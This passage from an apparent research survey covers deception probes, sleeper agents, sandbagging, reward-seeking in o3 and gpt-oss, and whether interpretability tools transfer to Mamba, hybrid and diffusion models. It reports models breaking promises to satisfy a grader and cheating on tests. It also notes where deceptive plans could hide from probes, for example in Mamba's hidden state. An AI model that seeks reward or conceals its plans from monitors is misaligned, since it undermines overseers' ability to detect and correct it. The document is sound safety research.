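Truthfulness probes like those Sadeghi and Becker transferred respond to whether an answer is true, and their experiment did not involve lying. Work on deception itself began with models trained to misbehave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code. A linear probe predicted almost perfectly when a model was about to do this, even though the researchers had built the probe only from generic contrasts, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. They warned that the signal might be so clear because they had deliberately trained the models to behave this way.

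*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested whether a deception probe trained on one model family works on another. Three small transformers, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under an instruction to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong. To make activations comparable across models, Nyoma represented each one as a list of 48 numbers, which were its similarities to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. A probe trained on these lists in one family scored 0.87–0.98 in another, with a mean of 0.933.

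Every lie came after an invitation to play the fiction game, and every honest answer came after a short, direct question, so a probe could score well just by detecting the game. Nyoma addressed this with a second format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. A probe trained on one format and tested on the other, in a different model family, scored 0.821 on average. It was therefore detecting more than the wording of one template, but it may have been detecting the instruction to deceive, which both templates contain.

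The honest and deceptive prompts also differed in length. When Nyoma added a few dozen tokens of meaningless filler to the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, transfer scores between Qwen and SmolLM2 were still 0.87–0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3, the score fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe rated almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. Nyoma treats the case as unresolved but suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually to filler.

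Steering failed altogether. Nyoma subtracted Qwen's average activations on honest answers from its average on lies, then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered eight questions it could answer correctly. The model never gave a plausible false answer. It produced fantasy, such as "Harmony" for Mercury, which at first looked like success because the right answer disappeared every time. Subtracting the vector while the model was lying never restored the correct answer.

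The failure is more informative than an ordinary probe's would be because Nyoma used a difference of averages. Sadeghi and Becker found that these steer better than probes, which often steer badly. Fantasy would also be expected if the vector mainly represented the fiction game, but that can't be the whole explanation because a vector from the bluffing game did no better.

Nyoma also has evidence that depends less on a single direction. It measures how complex the activations are by the share of their variation outside the eight strongest directions. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer correctly except after a trigger, and another learned only the wrong answers. When both gave the same wrong answer, the measure was more than twice as high in the copy that had also learned the right one. This could be a sign of suppressed knowledge, but only that copy's prompts contained the trigger, and the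 measure also rises with prompt length. In the bluffing game, where Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3 made up their own lies, all 35 lies scored higher than truthful answers to the same questions, though the prompt had given the models the aim of deceiving.

### Different lies within one model

A probe can fail even on the same model if the kind of deception changes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a method for training probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a year earlier. A model reads the same factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. The method excludes the statement's last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply detect whether the statement is true.

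Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the statements 2.5%. The pattern was nearly identical in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the instructions explained 71.0%. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and compared the resulting probes with the generic one:

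| Test set | Generic probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lies the model was plainly told to tell | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the specialised probes work, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each one after seeing its score on that test set. When they wrote new test sets for each kind of deception, the probe designed for that kind beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Using the single best probe for all ten test sets raised the average score only from 0.689 to 0.721.

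A score of 0.374 means that the generic probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the generic probe flags the answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The generic probe also flagged ordinary fiction.

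Probe scores thus fell far more between kinds of deception within Gemma than between model families in most of Nyoma's tests. Gemma's activations did contain the information needed to identify deception in each set, at least for nine of the ten test sets, where probes trained on part of a set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Either the different kinds of deception lie along different directions, or each test set has its own giveaways that a probe can learn.

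Building a probe the same way in a new model doesn't guarantee that it will work either. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original probe scored above 0.96 at detecting deliberate underperformance, but a probe built with the same instructions in Gemma scored 0.518. The model size, layer and replies also differed, so the cause is unclear. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector it calls a knowledge direction. The detector averaged 0.775 across the test sets for Mistral but only 0.546 for Qwen and 0.515 for Gemma, and it fell to 0.277 on lies that Gemma was instructed to tell.

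### From instructed lies to strategic deception

The deception probe that transferred well between model families in *Rift* was trained on lies that someone requested. Much of the available data also consists of requested lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains its probes on replies from Liars' Bench, where a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The correct answers show that the model knew the truth. But safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to serve its own aims, and a probe that detects requested lies may not detect strategic ones.

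A probe that separates instructed lies from honest answers could be responding to the instruction, to the model's knowledge that its statement is false, or to an aim of misleading the listener. Instructed lies usually combine all three and honest answers usually have none, so even a perfect score cannot reveal which one the probe detects. Other replies can:

| Reply | Flagged if the probe detects the instruction | Flagged if it detects known falsehood | Flagged if it detects an aim to mislead |
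|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer from a model told to lie | Yes | No | No |
| A false answer that training made automatic, as with the user called Alice | No | Yes | No |
| A true but misleading answer that nobody requested | No | No | Yes |
| A lie that nobody requested, told to hide a failed software test | No | Yes | Yes |

To test transfer, researchers could train a probe on instructed lies in a transformer, fix its alarm threshold, and transfer it to a Mamba model by the probe rule, with maps fitted on neutral text. They would then run it unadjusted on all four kinds of reply in both models. The last two kinds would require situations in which misleading someone helps the model reach a goal, and versions of the same length and almost the same wording in which it doesn't. A detector of strategic deception should flag only the replies in which the incentive leads the model to mislead.

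Testing the probe in both models matters because it may not detect unrequested lies even in the transformer. If it missed them in both models, the researchers would have transferred a signal for instructions, and the failure in Mamba would not be evidence about architecture. If it detected them only in the transformer, the probe would have failed to transfer. Before attributing that failure to architecture, the researchers would also have to train a new probe on Mamba's own unrequested lies, because the map between the models could be at fault.

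Researchers would also have to keep the instruction from revealing the answer to the probe. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* does this by giving the probe the question and the reply but withholding the system prompt, which contains the developer's or researcher's background instructions. However, a model that processes its reply without those instructions may no longer represent why it gave that reply.

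Collecting the lies would be the hardest part. When Nyoma put social pressure on Qwen without giving it a role to play, the model gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it knew. Existing collections also cover models unevenly. *Audits Need Access* tests its probes on three further kinds of lie, but the collections include all three only for Llama. They include one kind for Gemma and the other two for Mistral, so researchers could not use them to compare a probe in Gemma and Mistral on the same kind of lie.

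## Do goals have a comparable place in different networks?

If a model lies to hide a failed software test, a developer would rather find the goal behind the lies than catch them one at a time. Researchers have come closest to locating goals in networks that play games, because they can see the board, tell where a network is heading, and check whether editing its activations changes where it goes.

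### A target in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, a few measures of distance to the cheese predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network therefore seems to have two aims, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and is more likely to go to the cheese when it is nearby.

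About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 × 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 in which the high values tracked the cheese's location. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

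A much smaller edit also worked to some extent. When the researchers raised a single number out of 32,768, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze. They scored each edit by the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ that the network would take each step of the direct path to the chosen square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

In small mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all eleven. These scores apply to each step, not the whole path, so with a score of 0.647 the network has only about a 1% chance of finishing a ten-step path without a wrong step. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

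### Plans in Sokoban and chess

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that combines convolution with recurrence. Its three recurrent layers update three times before each move, and it solves 97.3% of new levels. It was not given a model of the game to search through. But Guez and colleagues, who introduced this type of network in 2019, found that it solves more levels when it has to stand still for a few steps first, as if it were using the extra steps to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues later found the same effect.

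Bush and colleagues guessed what a plan might consist of. They trained one probe to predict, for every square, whether the player would push a box off it later in the level and, if so, in which direction, and a second to predict the player's own movements. Both probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given only the board, and their predictions improved while the player stood still. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the probes first showed a short route that was blocked, then a longer one in its place.

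To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' vectors to the activations at a few squares to make the network plan the long route. This succeeded in 90–99% of attempts for the player's movements, depending on the layer, and in 56–81% for boxes. Random vectors of a similar size succeeded in 4–34%.

The chess evidence comes from a transformer. Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. It has 15 layers and processes each of the board's 64 squares the way a text transformer processes a token. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the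 network looks ahead, it should have some record of h4 before it moves the knight.

Jenner and colleagues copied activations, one square at a time, from a slightly altered board where the winning move was weaker. Copying them at the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying them at the most important unrelated square reduced the log odds by only 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that head to zero would have lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

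These figures come from a favourable selection of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve and a weaker version could not. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines of play, but that this behaviour varies greatly from one position to another.

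A convolutional network, a recurrent one and a transformer all have activations that show where they are heading, and editing those activations changes what they do. But comparing the three cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because the research methods, games and training also differed. The maze researchers found their channels by eye, the Sokoban researchers began with a guess about concepts, and the chess researchers began with causal effects and then designed their probe to imitate an attention head. Leela's network also learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's explicit search, which might encourage look-ahead.

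### The same plan in four networks

Bush and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, which they present as preliminary. They changed the network but kept the game, the training method and the two probes the same. One alternative had a single recurrent layer that updated nine times per move, and another had nine layers that each updated once. The third was a ResNet, a convolutional network with no recurrence.

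| Network | Where the plan was easiest to read | Where editing worked best |
|---|---|---|
| 3 recurrent layers, 3 updates | All three layers | Third layer |
| 1 recurrent layer, 9 updates | Its only layer | Its only layer |
| 9 recurrent layers, 1 update | Box routes in layers 6–8, player's route in 8–9 | Box routes in layer 6, player's route in later layers |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Box routes around block 10, player's route around block 16 | First block |

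Probes could detect the same two concepts in all four networks, and adding the probes' vectors redirected each network, although the vectors had to be four times as large in the deeper ones. The ResNet has no memory to update, but its plan seemed to develop from block to block much as the recurrent network's plan developed from update to update.

The place to edit box routes differed between the two networks. In the nine-layer network, it was two-thirds of the way up. That depth corresponds to roughly block 16 of the ResNet, but the place to intervene in the ResNet was the first block. Even within the nine-layer network, box routes were slightly easier to read in layer 8 but much easier to change in layer 6. These results are good evidence that the procedure transfers and some evidence for a shared algorithm, but they are evidence against assuming that a location transfers unchanged.

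The finding transferred less well to a new game than to new networks. When Bush and colleagues trained the original network design on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little sign of the concept that had represented the player's route in Sokoban. After some experimenting, they found a version limited to the next 16 steps. They suspect that even this only correlates with what the network plans, which often seems to be a path to a particular pill or ghost. This is one preliminary result, but it suggests that developers should worry about whether findings transfer to new tasks as well as new architectures.

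All these networks also have a built-in map of the board, which language models lack. The recurrent networks and the ResNet keep an 8 × 8 grid that matches the Sokoban board, and Leela has a separate position for every square, so the researchers could look up the square they were interested in. A language model whose goal is to convince its user that a test has passed has no corresponding position for that outcome. These methods would therefore probably be harder to apply to Mamba, or even to Llama, than their success in games suggests.

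A natural next experiment would be to give the same puzzles to older versions of Leela, which are convolutional, and see whether the square of the third move matters in them too.

### Finding a target without finding the aim

It's also debatable whether anyone in these studies found a goal. The eleven maze channels record where the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues filled them with activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the network ignored that location, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner. The edit therefore seems to have changed the network's information about the maze without changing its preferences. In the earlier model of choice, where a system picks the outcome with the highest value of w·φ(o), the researchers found part of φ. They predicted the balance between the two aims from the layout of the maze but did not locate it inside the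 network.

A probe needs examples with and without the property it is meant to detect, which makes w harder to find. The cheese can be in many places, and the next box can go in four directions, but Leela tries to win in every position it sees. If part of its activations represented winning as the aim, that part might hardly vary, and a probe would have nothing to separate. The goals that matter most for safety could present the same problem, since a model with a settled aim would have it in every conversation.

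A readable plan does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. A monitor that read only the plan would predict the wrong move in such positions.

Behaviour in training is also a poor guide to an agent's goals, as the cheese-in-the-corner example shows. Nobody yet has a principled way to predict from an agent's training which goals it will pursue elsewhere, so Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. If two networks with the same design can acquire different goals from different training, a comparison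 across architectures has to keep the training the same, as Bush and colleagues did.

### Objectives that researchers plant in language models

Fine-tuning lets researchers compare a model before and after they give it a new goal, a contrast they lack when the goal is fixed. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Part of the training used invented documents that described the flaws. The model also exploited some flaws that appeared only in these documents. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

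This shows that an audit can uncover a hidden objective in at least one transformer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the objective has a specific location in the network. A sparse autoencoder could easily pick up the knowledge of the flaws that the model gained from the documents, and an auditor could guess the objective from that. To separate the knowledge from the motive, the researchers would need a copy of the model that was trained on the documents but never learned to exploit the flaws. If the same features were active in that copy, they would represent the flaws rather than the goal of exploiting them.

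Another result from 2025 looks more like a shared location. Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B on narrow collections of bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and the copies then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers computed a direction from one copy's misaligned and aligned answers. Removing that direction from other copies, including some trained on a different kind of bad advice, made them behave much better too.

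But the copies all started from the same weights, so their coordinates already matched, and whatever Qwen had learned about malicious characters was in the same place in each of them. The result is good evidence that different fine-tuning data can push one model in the same direction, but it provides no evidence about Llama, let alone an architecture as different as Mamba. A test of transfer would use a map fitted on neutral text to carry the direction into a misaligned model from another family, then check whether removing it there reduced the misalignment. The direction may also be closer to a type of character than to a goal, since malicious answers about medicine and about money need not serve a common outcome.

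### Does training produce the same goals?

Training could give different networks the same goals even if those goals have no common location. The most discussed candidate is reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs, and a model might learn to pursue whatever the grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. In training, a reward-seeking model may behave just like one that pursues the goals its developers intended.

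To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

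The documents had to contrast the grader with another authority. In earlier trials, they described one authority at a time, and models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the method with this contrast on copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that they had trained to please the grader, users or the company's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right authority for each copy.

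They applied it to successive versions of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. The share of attempts in which the model broke its promise was as follows:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though by varying amounts. Conflicts that did not involve the grader showed little change. In a separate experiment, teaching gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

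These findings all come from one developer's models, and the o3 versions come from one run. Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents training environments that are easier to cheat in differently from those that are harder, and that this difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. This comes closer to locating a goal than anything in the game studies, but it doesn't show that o3 has a similar representation in a similar place.

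*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find that the training made it a reward-seeker. Olmo's training may have been too limited to produce the effect, or the effect may be less general than the o3 results suggest.

### Why varied training might favour one strategy

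Researchers have begun to work out when it would. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s say how strongly an answer shows some trait, T be the trait's current average level, and ω be the factor by which a step of training changes an answer's probability. If each answer's trait score stays fixed, then

change in T = Cov(ω, s) = E[ωs] − T,

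where E is the average over the model's current answers. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and one step of training makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. Then E[ωs] is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, the change is 0.1, and the share rises to 30%. The trait doesn't have to earn any reward itself. It spreads if it tends to occur in the answers that do. In one set of simulations, the paper keeps the rewards fixed and changes only which answers carry the trait, so the model's reward improves identically each time while the trait behaves differently.

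The equation doesn't refer to layers or attention, so it applies as well to Mamba as to Llama. Architecture could still affect ω, because training on one problem may change a model's answers to other problems in ways that depend on the architecture.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers a common way to test them.

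*Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. An invented example shows why it might. Suppose a training run has twelve rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earned the reward. At the start, the general strategy "find out what the grader wants" has a thousandth of the weight of each specialised habit, such as "copy the format of the example". If all twelve rounds use the same environment, the general strategy and the habit that works there both double twelve times, so the general strategy still has a thousandth of that habit's weight. If the rounds use twelve different environments, and a different habit works in each, every habit doubles once while the general strategy doubles twelve times. The general strategy then has about twice the weight of any single habit, because 2¹¹/1,000 is about 2.

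*Physics of RL* makes the argument with a fuller toy model. In it, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be before reward-seeking takes over, following an approximate power law. Real training may not behave like this, because both models assume that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy in the others, which has to be tested empirically.

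The argument also has a gap that matters for safety, because variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. "Do what the developer intends" also works across environments, as long as the grader scores answers correctly. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader makes mistakes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. One model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, while another seeks it so that developers will leave some other aim intact. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seekers, since both do what they think the grader will reward while somebody is watching. But the second has no reason to continue when nobody is watching. "Reward-seeker" could therefore turn out to be like jade, a single name for different things, and so a poor basis for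 predicting unsupervised behaviour.

This evidence supports the view that different networks converge on goals that serve the same function. Reinforcement learning scores outputs, so it strengthens any internal arrangement that produces the rewarded ones, wherever it is in the network. A developer who gives a Mamba-based agent long and varied training therefore has some reason to check it for reward-seeking, and could use the method of Højmark and colleagues with few changes because it doesn't use activations. But this evidence gives the developer no reason to expect a representation of the grader at the depth where someone found one in a transformer.

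### Goals with no single place

Some researchers doubt that a goal has a place in a network at all. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models as collections of computations that particular contexts activate. For example, a robot might grab any rubbish near the centre of its view. With hundreds of such habits, it might keep a room tidy even though nothing inside it represents a tidy room. The maze network shows this kind of context dependence to a mild degree, since nearby cheese makes it more likely to pursue cheese.

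A goal may also come from outside the weights. If a company instructs a model to sell as many subscriptions as possible, searching the weights for that goal would reveal only a general ability to follow instructions. And an agent may keep its long-term plan in a notes file, as in the scenario discussed earlier.

People usually reply that a probe can read a state spread over thousands of activations. If each of the eleven maze channels gave an independent, equally noisy estimate of the cheese's position, averaging them would cut the typical error by a factor of √11, or about 3.3. Spreading information over many units can therefore make it easier to read.

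This works for a state spread over many activations, but not for a goal made up of many separate habits, because the habits may have no common quantity to add up. A probe trained on the robot's behaviour with cans would fail on newspapers if a different habit handled them, much as deception probes fail on unfamiliar kinds of lies.

Researchers can test which description fits a given model. If a single change alters its behaviour in many situations at once, its behaviour in those situations probably depends on a shared state. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence for such a state. They measured sensitivity to the grader with three unrelated features of coding style and found that the results correlated highly, which would be surprising if each depended on its own habit. They limit the claim to coding, however, and think that a model could seek reward in agentic tasks and follow quite different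 rules in ordinary chat.

Goals that come from a prompt pose a problem, but they also let researchers contrast two goals in the same model, which a fixed goal does not allow. Researchers can give Llama and Mamba the same instructions and change only the aim, for example from selling the more expensive of two subscriptions to selling the cheaper one. In each model, they can look for activations that differ between the two aims but stay the same across customers. They could then swap those activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

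An assigned goal may still work differently from one built in by training, just as instructed lies may differ from strategic ones. For built-in goals, the closest available contrast is between versions of a model saved before and after the goal appeared, which made the o3 comparison possible. Outside researchers rarely have such versions of commercial models, so for now they would have to rely on open models like Olmo, where the goal didn't appear.

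## Which interpretability tools survive a change of architecture?

Researchers can look for a goal or a lie in Mamba only with tools that run on it, and some tools depend on much more of a network's design than others. Attention maps work only on models with attention. Researchers can read a model's provisional answer from a middle layer only if every layer adds to a running state, so that the output layer can interpret it early. Sparse autoencoders need only activations, and probes need activations and labelled examples. Patching, which copies activations from one run into another, requires two runs whose positions match. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if the model reasons in words.

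The newest designs include looped models, which run the same block of layers several times for each token, and latent reasoning models, which reason in vectors instead of text. In this table, "tested" means researchers ran the tool largely unchanged, "adapted" means they had to modify it, and "untested" means none of the studies compared here tried it. A tool can count as tested even if no one has used it to look for deception.

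| Tool | What it needs | Recurrent | Hybrid | Diffusion | Looped | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | Attention | Adapted | Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested |
| Intermediate readouts | A running state shared across layers | Tested | Tested | Untested | Adapted | Tested |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | Tested | Tested | Untested | Tested | Tested |
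| Sparse autoencoders | Activations | Tested | Untested | Adapted | Untested | Untested |
| Steering | Activations and contrasting examples | Tested | Tested | Adapted | Adapted | Untested |
| Patching | Matched positions | Adapted | Adapted | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Adapted |

The problem in the last row is smaller than it looks. A Mamba or diffusion model can write out its reasoning, and a monitor can read the text without knowing which architecture produced it. But the text may not reflect the model's actual reasoning equally well in every architecture.

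### Early tests on Mamba and RWKV

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three transformer tools on recurrent networks. For the first, steering, they computed difference-of-averages vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or objecting to being changed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the vectors changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset, the largest change was about 0.2. Vectors for sycophancy and refusal had little effect in either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some vectors, but more consistently across layers.

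Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent networks through their hidden states. This worked, but steering both the state and the ordinary activations was only slightly better than steering only one of them, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

They then tested methods for reading a model's predictions from its intermediate layers. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the activations of an earlier layer. The tuned lens first passes those activations through a linear map fitted for that layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens was more accurate than the logit lens and improved steadily with depth. But Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input words and to score possible next words, so in its earliest layers the lens returned the input words, which someone used to other models could mistake for predictions.

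In their experiment closest to deception, Paulo and colleagues used models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with a different name, which the models had been trained to answer correctly, and then tested the probes on hard questions with "Bob". They ran the experiment on Mamba and BTLM but not on RWKV. A probe built from a difference of averages had a mean AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. It did very well on sentiment in both models (0.98 and 0.97) but no better than chance on modular addition in Mamba (0.49). Both models did poorly on modular addition even without "Bob", so there was little knowledge to recover.

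This is good evidence that the procedure for building a truth probe carries over to a network without attention. It is weaker evidence about deception, because making errors on cue may be only a trained reflex, as with the user called Alice. Paulo and colleagues trained new probes on Mamba, so unlike the studies of mapped probes, they did not test whether a probe could be moved from one architecture to another.

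### An attention map for a network without attention

Attention maps seem the least likely tool to work on Mamba, but in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) found a way to compute them. For a single channel, which processes one number xₜ per token, Mamba's main computation is

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ.

Here h is the hidden state and y is the output. A determines how much of the old state survives, B determines how the new token enters it, and C determines what the model reads out. All three depend on the text. Replacing hₜ₋₁ with its own formula, then hₜ₋₂ and so on back to the first token, expresses the output at position i as a weighted sum of all the inputs up to that point. The weight on token j is

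αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ.

If B and C are 1 and the state keeps half its contents at each step (A = 0.5), a token three steps back has a weight of 0.5³, or 0.125. Mamba can keep A close to 1, which preserves a token for much longer. The weights α form a table of how much each token affects each later one, as an attention map does.

The rewriting is exact, but the old tools still needed changes. Mamba's implicit attention weights, unlike a transformer's, need not be positive or add up to 1. Mamba also has far more attention maps. A small vision version has 384 channels in each layer, each with its own map, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues averaged over the channels. They also adapted a method that traces a classifier's decision back to parts of its input. The transformer version uses the gradient of each attention map, but a Mamba block also contains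 a convolution and a gate that can suppress its output. They therefore used the gradient of the block's output after the gate, and replaced the original method's relevance scores with the implicit attention maps.

The adapted tools gave useful results in the main tests, which used image classifiers. The simplest maps separated objects from their backgrounds with 67.6% pixel accuracy in Mamba and 59.7% in a transformer. The more elaborate attribution method, which had needed the most adaptation, still worked better in its original setting, with 79.3% accuracy in the transformer and 74.7% in Mamba.

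The equations also imply that a deceptive plan could go unnoticed in the hidden state. Suppose the state holds two numbers, (3, 5), and C is currently (1, 0). The output is 3, and the 5 has no effect on it until C changes. A plan that the model formed early in a conversation could likewise remain in the state while probes on the layer's output found nothing. In a transformer, a plan could similarly go unnoticed in the keys and values stored for earlier tokens. Researchers could train probes directly on Mamba's hidden state, but Paulo and colleagues left extracting knowledge from it to future work, and most tools still read the layer outputs.

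### Hybrids store information in two places

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among the models that now combine recurrent and attention layers, and describes their internal activation dynamics as poorly understood. These models could hold a plan in their recurrent states, in their stored keys and values, or partly in each.

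Some transformer tools work on hybrid models without modification. With the logit lens, Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's answer to a lookup question first became readable after layer 19, an attention layer. Patching took more thought. To find where the model stored which item it was looking for, they took the hidden states of three consecutive recurrent layers from a run with a different question and copied them in just before the last token. The model then answered the other question 99% of the time. When they replaced only the input to those layers at the last token, the answer never changed.

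Copying the output of any one of the three layers also had no effect. Researchers who patched one layer at a time might conclude that none of the three mattered. An attention map could mislead them too. When Zeng and colleagues removed the block of three layers, the share of attention that layer 19 gave to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later layers compensated.

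Patching has a further limitation, which doesn't depend on architecture. The prompts in this experiment differed only in which item they asked about, but honest and deceptive conversations rarely match that closely unless researchers construct them to.

### Diffusion models plan the end before writing the beginning

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, two diffusion language models. Part of the text is masked on each pass, so they could train on activations at masked positions or at visible ones, and they tried both. The models process the whole text repeatedly, so steering also required choosing the passes and positions at which to add the vector. They added it on each of 30 passes, at every position in Dream and, in LLaDA, only at those still masked.

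In an automated check, many of the resulting features had descriptions that predicted when they would be active. Wang, Jiang and colleagues scored steering by how strongly the intended concept appeared in the text, adjusted for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the best score was 0.38 for Dream and −0.02 for Qwen2.5-7B, a transformer that generates one token at a time. In a middle layer, Qwen scored slightly higher, with 0.14 to Dream's 0.11. The researchers conclude that steering is often more effective in diffusion models, though part of the advantage may come from steering the whole text repeatedly.

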